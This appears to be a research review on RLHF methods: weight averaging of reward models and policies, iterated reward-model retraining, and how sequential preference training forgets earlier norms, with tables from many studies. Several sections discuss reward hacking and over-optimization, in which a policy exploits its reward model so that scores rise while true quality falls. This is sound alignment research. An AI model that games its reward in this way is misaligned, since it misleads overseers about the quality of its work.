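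The effect of averaging varied by layer, and averaging only the lowest eight of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues explain this with a theoretical model in which averaging helps more when two tasks are similar, because the averaged model can draw on a wider range of useful features. Lower layers handle general functions such as representing words, which chat and translation both need. If two tasks have nothing in common, the theory predicts no gain for either. It doesn't cover two datasets that contain the same question with opposite answers.

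Lin and colleagues' improved method, heterogeneous model averaging, divides the network into three groups of layers and chooses a share for each to maximise the reward while keeping the average share fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, it raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gain in win rate is close to the sampling error for that test's 805 prompts. They recommend α = 0.2, which by the formula keeps only a fifth of the change from RLHF, yet surprisingly the preference scores did not fall.

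They did suffer in several experiments by Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. Their alternative merges a little at every training step instead of once at the end. The version called OnDARE updates the policy by

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,F(\tau_r)$$

where Δθ is the ordinary update, τ_r is the total change that supervised fine-tuning made to the pretrained model, and F randomly sets most entries to zero. The table shows changes relative to ordinary DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. AlpacaEval is the preference test that Lin and colleagues used, here with a correction for length.

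| Method | Qwen 7B, benchmark average | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, benchmark average | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear merge | −0.2 | −1.65 | −1.2 | +0.02 |
| One merge with random dropping (DARE) | +0.2 | −1.59 | +0.5 | +0.18 |
| OnDARE | +1.1 | +0.28 | +1.3 | +1.57 |

OnDARE looks better than merging once, but there was little alignment tax for it to remove. Ordinary DPO raised the benchmark average from 57.3 to 58.4 for Qwen and from 57.7 to 58.0 for Llama, although some individual skills declined, such as Qwen's ability to avoid switching languages mid-answer.

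The method's last term adds the old change again at every step, which pushes the policy further in the direction of supervised fine-tuning instead of returning it to the old model. If that training taught a norm that people have since abandoned, the method reinforces that norm too. The weight α has to be tiny. The benchmark average for a 1.8-billion-parameter model was highest at α = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and collapsed to 7.4 at the strongest setting. Storing τ_r for an 8-billion-parameter model takes another 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

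### Use by developers

At least two large developers have used averaging in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a chat model. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that at each reward-modelling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO stage, it averaged models from experiments with different versions of the data or different training settings. The versions could include data from successive feedback rounds, but Meta doesn't say whether they did or give the averaging weights.

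Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of WARM and WARP among the methods used in the model's reinforcement learning phase, and weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback among the sources of reward. This is good evidence that the methods are practical for a released model. But Google cites them as ways to improve helpfulness and other abilities, so the report provides no evidence about whether they help retain older preferences.

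More recent reports describe averaging during pretraining. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that merging recent checkpoints improved benchmark results by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant, and that alignment started from a merged base model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints, which spanned roughly 8 billion tokens of training.

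Those checkpoints all lie on one training path. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) argues that simple averaging suits this case because successive updates are strongly correlated, so the average smooths out noise and keeps the changes that accumulate steadily. A reward model that a developer updates every year also follows a single path, but the differences between its yearly versions may reflect changes in what people want, in which case it would be a mistake to smooth them out.

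### Old and new norms in an averaged model

The reward models in WARM all trained on the same pairs, so each could learn every norm. Keeping a 2023 norm in a 2026 model is a different problem, because the 2026 pairs may not cover that norm at all. A developer could train one reward model on each year's pairs from 2023 to 2026, starting from the same pretrained model each time, and average the four models' weights. By the p² rule, a norm found only in the 2023 pairs would then keep 1/16 of its strength. Averaging the models' scores instead would keep 1/4.

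A norm that first appears in 2026 is also reduced to 1/16, so the effect that protects WARM from labelling errors weakens new judgments too. Real networks won't follow the rule exactly, but averaging is likely to favour norms that many of the models learned, whether or not people still hold them.

Changing the shares doesn't solve this. The next table uses the earlier example, in which a new reward model reverses one norm and is neutral on another that still holds. Each entry is the merged model's predicted probability that judges prefer A, assuming score gaps change linearly between the two models.

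| Share of the old model | Reversed norm (+2 and −3) | Valid norm (+2 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 25% | 15% | 62% |
| 50% | 38% | 73% |
| 75% | 68% | 82% |
| 100% | 88% | 88% |

As with the choice of reference model, no share gives both the 5% and the 88% that the developer wants. Separate shares for each group of layers would help only if the two norms depended on different layers.

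Some methods offer finer control. *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a model separately on different rewards and interpolates between the resulting weights, which suits qualities that people want at the same time. *Tunable MAGMAX* (2026) controls how many parameter changes the merged model takes from each task, using task weights that the developer sets or that the method estimates from data similar to the intended use. A developer could treat each year's preferences as a task and give recent years more weight. But the parameter changes from 2023, for example, would reflect both outdated norms and ones that are still valid, and the weight for that year would apply to both.

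There is little direct evidence on merging models across successive preference datasets. COFS-DPO merged models trained on two groups of Reddit summaries that called for much the same judgments, and Wolf and colleagues averaged reward models from successive rounds of simulated feedback. Neither experiment includes a norm that judges later reversed.

*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) adds artificial visual cues to images to study how different kinds of knowledge interact when models are merged. The cues are linked to the labels but separate from the main content. Researchers could adapt this design to preference data by planting one norm in every round of pairs, another in the first round only, and a third that reverses halfway through. Testing the merged model on each norm separately would show whether averaging had kept the first two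 and dropped the old form of the third.

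## Simulated rounds of reward-model retraining

Averaging reward models can delay reward hacking. Iterated RLHF instead retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this process to test what developers should carry over from one round to the next.

### Over-optimization with constant values

Over-optimization is the loss of quality caused by reward hacking. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores, but human-judged quality improves at first and then often declines.

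Suppose the quality of an answer rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 200 words, then falls at the same rate. The starting policy writes between 50 and 150 words, so judges tend to prefer its longer answers, and the reward model learns to add 1 point per 100 words. That rule is correct for every answer in D1. The policy then learns to write longer answers. At 400 words the reward model gives an answer 4 points, but its true quality is 0. If judges with the same preferences as before now compare answers of 300 and 400 words, they choose the shorter one 73% of the time, whereas the reward model predicts 27%. Labels on these longer answers would correct the error.

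A reward model trained on the new pairs alone would make the opposite mistake. Those pairs contain only long answers, where shorter is better, so the model might well score a 50-word answer above a 150-word one. To learn that quality peaks at 200 words, a reward model must be trained on both batches and be flexible enough to fit a peak.

More labels on the starting policy's answers may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider reward models that cannot represent human preferences exactly. The model that best fits the starting policy's answers then generally differs from the one that best fits the current policy's answers, even with unlimited labels. Their remedy reuses the old labels but weights each pair by how much likelier its two answers have become:

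$$w = \frac{\pi_k(y_w|x)\,\pi_k(y_l|x)}{\pi_1(y_w|x)\,\pi_1(y_l|x)}$$

Here π_1 is the starting policy and π_k is the current one. If π_k is three times as likely as π_1 to produce one answer in a pair and twice as likely to produce the other, the pair counts six times. Periodically retraining the reward model with these weights beat ordinary PPO and DPO on summarization and chat, without any new labels.

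The weights can become extreme. If the current policy makes every token of two 100-token answers 5% more likely, the pair's weight is about 17,000. The derivation also assumes that the probability that judges prefer y_w hasn't changed, so that this probability cancels out. If judges' preferences have changed, the method only reweights their old judgments.

### Four rounds and three choices

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaces human raters. The policy has 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trains against have 70 or 160 million. These reward models are much smaller than the simulated rater in order to imitate how hard it is to capture human preferences in a model of limited capacity. Using a simulated rater also let the researchers score the policy often, and they did so on 2,000 unseen instructions after every 300 training steps.

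Each round has six steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater picks the better one.
2. **Choice of data:** the developer takes all the batches so far, only the latest one, or a sample from all of them that is the same size every round.
3. A new reward model trains on these pairs for five passes, always starting from the same base model.
4. **Choice of reward:** the developer uses the latest reward model, the mean or minimum score of all the reward models so far, or a single model with their averaged weights.
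5. **Choice of starting policy:** the developer restarts from the original supervised fine-tuned model, continues from the previous round's policy, or interpolates between the previous round's starting and final weights.
6. The policy trains against the chosen reward for 6,000 PPO steps.

Most configurations ran with eight random seeds, but the one that combined the latest data, the latest reward model and a restart had only four. A four-round run took about 35 hours on one GPU, and scoring it took another 18 hours.

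The KL penalty was very weak, with β set to 0.0001. A KL divergence of 200 would reduce the policy's reward by only 0.02 points, so the penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point. This makes over-optimization easy to observe, but a developer who uses a stronger penalty may see less of it.

### All, sampled or latest data

After a single round, the rater's score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that divergence with all three choices of data. Keeping every batch gave the best results, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling came second, slightly ahead of using the latest batch alone. The order was the same in the second round.

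The advantage of keeping all the pairs may come more from their number than from their age. In the fourth round, keeping them all meant training on 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000, and for about 625 steps instead of 156. Sampling and the latest batch used the same number of pairs, and including older answers helped only slightly in that comparison. This result is also less certain, because the latest-batch runs had only four seeds. Training a reward model on 4,000 pairs from the latest policy would have shown whether old answers are useful in themselves or only as a way to enlarge the dataset without collecting more pairs.

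Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the rater's and reward model's scores, not just the averages, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The mismatch between the distributions grew again when the policy moved far from its starting point, even in later rounds. This measure is imperfect because rescaling doesn't remove the arbitrary zero level of each prompt's scores.

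Further rounds of retraining might not converge to a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on answers from a policy trained against it. Known guarantees of convergence require that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers, and PPO doesn't generally satisfy this. In the answer-length example, a reward model that could learn only a linear function of length and was trained on only the latest batch might alternate between favouring long answers and short ones.

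### Combining reward models from different rounds

A developer can keep old reward models instead of old data. The next table continues the example with two reward models, one trained on short answers in the first round and the other on long answers in the second.

| Answer length | True quality | First model | Second model | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
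| 200 words | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 words | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 words | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The mean of the two models' scores is the same for every length, so it gives the policy no guidance. The minimum matches the true quality, but only because the two models happen to have compatible zero levels. Adding 2 to all the second model's scores would leave its preferences unchanged but move the peak of the minimum to 300 words.

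With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. This is less encouraging than the WARM results, perhaps because these reward models, unlike WARM's, trained on answers from different policies. The larger reward models generally did better, and taking the mean or minimum of the scores benefited most from the increase in size. By the fourth round, both methods came close to matching keeping all the data. Both require running every past reward model on every answer, so they save compute in training but use more for scoring with each round.

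The minimum of the reward models' scores would be a poor choice after a norm reverses, because an answer that judges have come to like would still score low if any earlier reward model rated it poorly.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their average score from the rater stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while runs that used the same sampling method but restarted each round kept improving. By the end, the continued policies had trained for 24,000 steps and the restarted ones for 6,000.

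Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied and left a better reward model little to reinforce. The loss of variety probably also makes the next batch of labels less useful, because the reward model learns little from a comparison of two nearly identical answers.

Interpolation, which is also the last stage of WARP, improved steadily over the rounds, especially with the larger reward model, but the worst seeds still performed poorly with it.

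When training restarts each round, only the preference data carries judgments from one round to the next, unless the developer also combines reward models. The choice of data therefore determines which earlier judgments are kept.

### Results from other retraining loops

Meta's work on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger supports keeping all the data, this time with human raters. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) retrained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on all the pairs collected so far whenever a new batch arrived. The table shows the model's accuracy on ratings of existing conversations.

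| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Before retraining, each reward model was only moderately better than chance on later batches. On ratings from live conversations, the September model scored between 50% and 51% on all three later batches. Retraining fixed this with almost no loss on earlier batches. Nie and colleagues credit keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so the labels seldom contradicted each other. The low scores on new batches can't be attributed entirely to the policy's new answers, because the users' conversations and the product also changed.

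Fresh data did not prevent over-optimization altogether. The twelfth version of Meta's chat model won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to the reward model for user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a live test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users interacted with the characters, fell by 2.9%. According to a second reward model, for internal traffic, the new version had won only 43.7% of comparisons. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and aims for a win rate of around 60%. Engagement is a different goal from answer quality, but as in the simulations, the reward rose while the result got worse.

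In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) give evidence that continuing to train a policy from its latest weights can work well. They updated a policy and a reward model this way, both based on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, after every 64 labels from a simulated rater. For comparison, they retrained both models from their initial weights after every 25,600 labels, using all the labels collected so far. Both procedures did much better than a single round of RLHF. When the continuous procedure also chose the most informative pairs to label, it matched a single round on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000.

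Continuous training collapsed at first. The learning signal for an answer was the reward model's predicted probability that it beats the other answer, minus 0.5. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse. For example, if the probability is 0.7, the signals for the two answers are 0.2 and −0.2, and a constant of 0.05 changes them to 0.25 and −0.15. Training then pushes down the losing answer less strongly. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse but gave worse results.

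The continued policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment trained for thousands of steps before the reward model was trained on any of their new answers. Asghari and colleagues' reward model was never more than one small batch behind. Long gaps between labels may therefore have caused much of the damage that Wolf and colleagues attribute to the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues also continued the reward model itself, which the four-round experiment did not include. Their prompts came in random order, so each batch resembled the last and the risk of forgetting was low.

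Retraining can even make matters worse, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns, and ordinary policy training ignores this effect. The policy can therefore concentrate on overrated answers and supply data that reinforces the error. They derive a correction to the reward, which in its simplified form is

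$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where U is the answer's true value and the squared gradient measures how much training on the answer would change its own score. The correction penalizes overrated answers and favours underrated ones.

In a test with a small neural network as the reward model, the ordinary policy approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The reward model trained on only the 50 most recent answers, with five new ones per round, so each answer dropped out after ten rounds. A larger network greatly reduced the problem, which agrees with the benefit of larger reward models in the four-round experiment. The failure therefore seems to be a risk of small models trained only on recent answers more than of retraining in general.

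True values are unknown in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the correction from how the reward model's scores changed in its last update. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, this version beat ordinary iterated training in 54.6% of decided comparisons, and the version with access to the simulated rater did so in 63.2%. These results show that the correction helped, but not that the ordinary policy got worse over time. The estimate could be useful when values change, because it penalizes an answer whose score has just fallen, whether the old score was an error or reflected a norm that has since been abandoned.

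Developers can also search deliberately for overrated answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes adding about 1,000 pairs containing such answers to the original preference data and training a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the method used to find these answers no longer succeeded, though a different method might have. The pairs needed no human labels because the procedure marks the overrated answer as the worse one. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes updating the reward model at every step, using its own sorting of the policy's answers into good and bad. This could keep the reward model accurate on new kinds of answers, but it adds no information about changes in what people want.

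### What a changing rater would add

The same frozen model rates the pairs in all four rounds of the experiment, so old labels are as correct as new ones. Discarding them can only lose information, so the design favours keeping old data. The result is good evidence for developers whose policy changes while people's judgments stay the same. If the rater had reversed a norm before the fourth round, up to 3,000 of the 4,000 pairs would have reflected the old norm, and the reward model would have had the same problem as in the earlier example of pooled labels.

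Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) tested a changing rater in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, but without a policy that writes new answers. They gave 10,000 preference pairs dates from 1 to 100 and switched to a different labelling reward model partway through. They also varied the share of pairs on which the two labellers disagreed. When the switch came late and nearly all the preferences reversed, ordinary DPO was up to 20% less accurate on current preferences than a version that gives older pairs less weight. When no more than 70% reversed, the two performed about equally well. With a switch halfway through, a 70% reversal makes only 35% of all the labels outdated, so most labels still match current preferences.

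A fuller experiment would put such a rater into the four-round loop. Some norms should reverse and others stay the same, with a separate score for each, as in the test suggested for merged models. The second rater should take over early enough to leave several rounds for recovery. The researchers would also need training sets of equal size to separate the effect of the labels' age from the effect of their number.

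It would also be worth having the new rater relabel the old answers, which takes almost no effort in a simulation. If training on the relabelled pairs works better than training on the original ones, the outdated judgments were causing the harm. If the relabelled pairs still did worse than an equal number of new pairs, the old answers themselves would be the problem, because they no longer resemble what the policy writes.

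## Measurements of which earlier preferences are lost

The four-round experiments scored the policy's answers as a whole, so they can't show which earlier judgments the policy still followed. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model with DPO on one objective and then on another, and tested it on both after each stage.

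### Eight training sequences

Four public datasets each supplied two objectives. Anthropic's HH-RLHF supplied helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF supplied the same two, but many of its harmlessness pairs compare a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which is an easy distinction to learn. HelpSteer2 supplied verbosity and coherence, and UltraFeedback supplied instruction following and honesty. Models were trained on each dataset's two objectives in both orders. Each training stage made one pass over at most 9,000 preference pairs and updated only a LoRA adapter.

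The table tracks results for the first objective in each sequence. Margins are relative to the original model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model favours the better answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no improvement.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
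|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
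| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training reduced the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, whereas helpfulness training reduced the harmlessness margin by 23.6%. The helpfulness margin was 0.731 before harmlessness training. With β at 0.3, this means the odds of the better answer over the worse one were about 11 times those in the original model, but only about twice those odds after harmlessness training.

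The order mattered less than it appears from these percentages. The model that learned harmlessness first ended with margins of 0.71 for harmlessness and 0.28 for helpfulness. The model that learned harmlessness second ended with 0.61 and 0.23. The final results for the two orders were also fairly close in the other three datasets. Helpfulness reached only 0.28 even when it came last, so coming first can't explain most of its loss. The formula for successive rounds also predicts that order doesn't matter when each round uses the latest policy as its reference, as these runs did.

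The strong harmlessness signal from PKU-SafeRLHF grew during later training. The UltraFeedback objectives reinforced each other, and training on instruction following alone had already raised the honesty margin to 7.5.

A developer could have predicted the direction of these changes before stage 2 by testing the stage 1 model on the second objective. In HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, stage 1 lowered the margin on the second objective, though by only 0.005 in one sequence, and stage 2 then lowered the margin on the first objective. In the other two datasets, both margins rose. Eight sequences with one listed random seed are a small sample, but the test takes little compute.

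### Stable averages and changed pairs

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin almost doubled after harmlessness training, while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. This is possible because a few large gains can outweigh many losses. Suppose four pairs each have a margin of 1, and further training moves two of them to −1 and two to 3. The average is still 1, but accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%.

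Bhandari and colleagues therefore followed individual pairs. They used a different margin, the average log-probability per token of the better answer minus that of the worse one. They sorted the pairs by this margin after stage 1 and divided them into quarters. In the table, a positive change is a gain for the first objective.

| Dataset and sequence | Average change | Pairs that improved | Change in lowest quarter | Change in highest quarter |
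|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | −0.013 | 47.5% | −0.025 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | −0.042 | 39.3% | 0.000 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | +0.023 | 60.9% | −0.011 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | +0.004 | 43.1% | +0.035 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | +0.080 | 71.8% | +0.032 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | +0.024 | 51.3% | +0.017 | +0.064 |
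| UltraFeedback: instruction following, honesty | +0.314 | 80.8% | +0.106 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instruction following | +0.332 | 78.3% | +0.019 | +1.027 |

The average coherence margin barely changed, yet fewer than half the pairs improved. Average scores on knowledge tests can hide changes in the same way. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B turned 10.8% of answers from right to wrong and 11.4% from wrong to right, after a correction for lucky guesses.

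In HH-RLHF, helpfulness losses were largest among the pairs on which the model had been most confident. This is partly expected, because some pairs reach the top quarter for confidence through quirks of one training run, which further training tends to undo. In UltraFeedback, the most confident pairs gained most, and this result is more convincing because it runs against that effect. A high per-token margin may also come from the original model rather than stage 1, so the HH-RLHF losses aren't necessarily losses of what stage 1 taught.

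The choice of margin can determine whether a preference appears to weaken or strengthen. Verbosity lost 6.7% of its margin in the first table but gained on average in the second. Suppose the better answer has 200 tokens and the worse one 100, and later training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The total margin falls by 0.3 × (2 − 1) = 0.3, close to the 0.27 that verbosity lost, while the per-token margin stays the same. Total log-probability is therefore a poor measure of forgetting when one answer is much longer than the other.

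### Whether the objectives conflict directly

Two objectives conflict directly if their gradients point in opposing directions, as in the earlier example of length and caution. The cosine of the angle between the gradients is then negative. If the cosine is 0, the gradients are perpendicular, so a small step on one objective barely affects the other.

During stage 2, Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the new and old objectives on a fixed batch of old pairs. In each of the eight sequences, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients was between −0.007 and +0.028. They conclude that direct conflict between the objectives probably isn't the main reason earlier preferences are lost, and suggest indirect drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of old pairs from the new data as possible causes. They call this evidence suggestive because it covers only the LoRA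 parameters, with five to eight measurements per run.

Noise is another reason for caution, because it pulls the measured cosines toward zero. The gradient from a small batch differs a good deal from the average over the whole dataset, and with 84 million parameters, the noise in two separate batches is nearly orthogonal. If the true average gradient were only a tenth of the length of each measured one, a true cosine of −0.5 would be measured as −0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.005, about the size of the HH-RLHF values.

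A second test found that the changes to the adapter in stage 2 were almost at right angles to the stage 1 adapter. This is little evidence about what the model had learned, because LoRA starts half of its matrices at random values. With the default settings of the software that Bhandari and colleagues used, those values alone give an adapter of this size a length of about 48.9, and the stage 1 adapters had lengths of 48.8 to 49.4. The test therefore compared the stage 2 changes mostly with random starting values, when it should have compared them with the stage 1 changes.

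The margins weakly suggest a more direct interaction between the objectives. The product of two gradients has the same sign whichever objective is trained first, so such an interaction would explain why the signs match across all eight sequences. Overlapping content in the datasets could also explain the match.

Near-perpendicular gradients do not guarantee that an earlier preference will be kept. Helpfulness in HH-RLHF lost most of its margin at an average cosine of −0.007. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, argue that such updates leave a model's general abilities intact. They sorted DPO pairs by how strongly the starting model already favoured either answer. General abilities fell by 0.08 points after training on the pairs with the weakest prior preference and by 0.84 points after training on a group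 with a much stronger one. They propose filtering out the riskier pairs. When norms change, that filter could remove the pairs a developer most needs, because a model that learned the old norm well will strongly favour the answer judges now reject.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Sequential DPO trains on stored answers, which several studies suggest contributes to forgetting. These studies compare supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. They mostly test knowledge and skills, so they are indirect evidence about preferences.

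In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some with supervised learning and others with reinforcement learning. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. For reinforcement learning they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier performance on the benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much of theirs.

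Their explanation is that many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a model is shown images of even digits and any even digit counts as a correct answer. For one image, its initial probabilities are 60% for 4, 10% for 8 and 30% for 7. Reinforcing only correct answers removes the 7 and keeps 4 and 8 in the ratio 6 to 1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.36 from the starting model. Supervised training on the label 8 moves the model to 100% for 8, which gives a divergence of 2.30.

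In a small image experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. Supervised training on the nearest correct labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. For the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

One of their comparisons is more relevant to DPO. SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning when it was used to train on stored right and wrong answers. A simple reinforcement method that used only the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on where the answers come from than on whether training also makes bad answers less likely. Iterated RLHF may cause less forgetting than sequential DPO because the policy generates the answers it learns from, but none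 of these studies compared the two on successive preference datasets.

*Retaining by Doing* includes a measure closer to preferences, the win rate against GPT-4 in the AlpacaEval chat test. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, which started with a win rate of 41.6%. The supervised answers came from a larger Llama model. Gains and losses are in percentage points, and the losses are averages over other tasks, including two safety tests.

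| Training task | Method | Gain on task | Loss on other tasks | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 | 23.5% |
| Instruction following | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 43.1% |
| General knowledge | Supervised | 11.1 | 38.5 | 11.6% |
| General knowledge | GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 | 41.2% |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Supervised | 25.5 | 36.4 | 0.0% |
| Arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 | 42.0% |

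Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most settings. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass, which takes less compute than generating them at every step.

The advantage also appears over longer sequences. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven tasks with images and text. Average forgetting was 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 with GRPO. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which may account for some of this gap. On one task, questions about pathology images, GRPO reached only 41.3%, against 62.2% with supervised fine-tuning. Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower forgetting to the way variation in rewards scales its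 updates. *Retaining by Doing* disputes an explanation based on how GRPO calculates advantages, because a simpler method without that calculation caused just as little forgetting.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is also weaker in some experiments. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation was 0.52, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In the same paper's simulations, models trained with reinforcement learning start to forget when the new target is far from anything they already do. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal circuits but learns the new task more slowly. That would be a drawback for a developer who wants the model to drop an old norm.

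*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model when both learned from answers by a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model even beat the reinforcement-trained models on one difficult science benchmark.

The released models that Harmon and colleagues examined show no clear gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They compared nearly 30 models with their earlier checkpoints and reported the two methods together because both showed similar forgetting. A mathematics model that Qwen trained with GRPO lost 21.4% of the test items, out of a possible 50.1%. Another Qwen reasoning model, QwQ-32B, lost only 5.4%. These models differ in size, data and starting point, so the comparison is less controlled than the experiments but closer to what developers release. For now, a developer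 can expect training on the policy's own answers to reduce forgetting, but can't rely on this training to prevent it.

### Forgetting that brief retraining can reverse

Some of these failures were formatting problems. Harmon and colleagues found that the GRPO-trained mathematics model often ignored the prompt's instructions and sometimes produced random multilingual text. Other models put their answers inside code or gave a number where the test asked for a letter. In such cases, a model may still have the knowledge but fail to use it.

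*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) tested whether a drop in accuracy means that knowledge has been erased. Accuracy on a first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a second. The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the first task's data and tested them on knowledge from the other half. The retraining didn't supply this knowledge, so accuracy should have stayed near zero if the second task had erased it. Accuracy recovered, and the researchers concluded that the knowledge was still there. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) argues more generally that a single accuracy measurement can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge, and notes that a different prompt can sometimes recover hidden knowledge.

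How much retraining this takes is less certain. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, writes that 50 to 100 examples are often enough and attributes this finding to the earlier paper. But the controlled experiment retrained on half of the old task, which is far more than a token sample. Wang also proposes classifying a loss as reversible when the model's internal representations have changed little but its first output token is wrong. That rule suits tasks with a fixed answer format better than preferences between two long answers.

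The recovery test needs a change to work for preferences. Retraining on half of a set of unrelated facts can't teach a model the other half, but retraining on half of the pairs that favour shorter answers teaches it the general rule, so good accuracy on the remaining pairs wouldn't show what it had kept from earlier training. A developer could instead take the updated model and one that never trained on D1, and retrain both on the same few old pairs. If the updated model needs fewer pairs to recover the rule, it had probably kept part of it.

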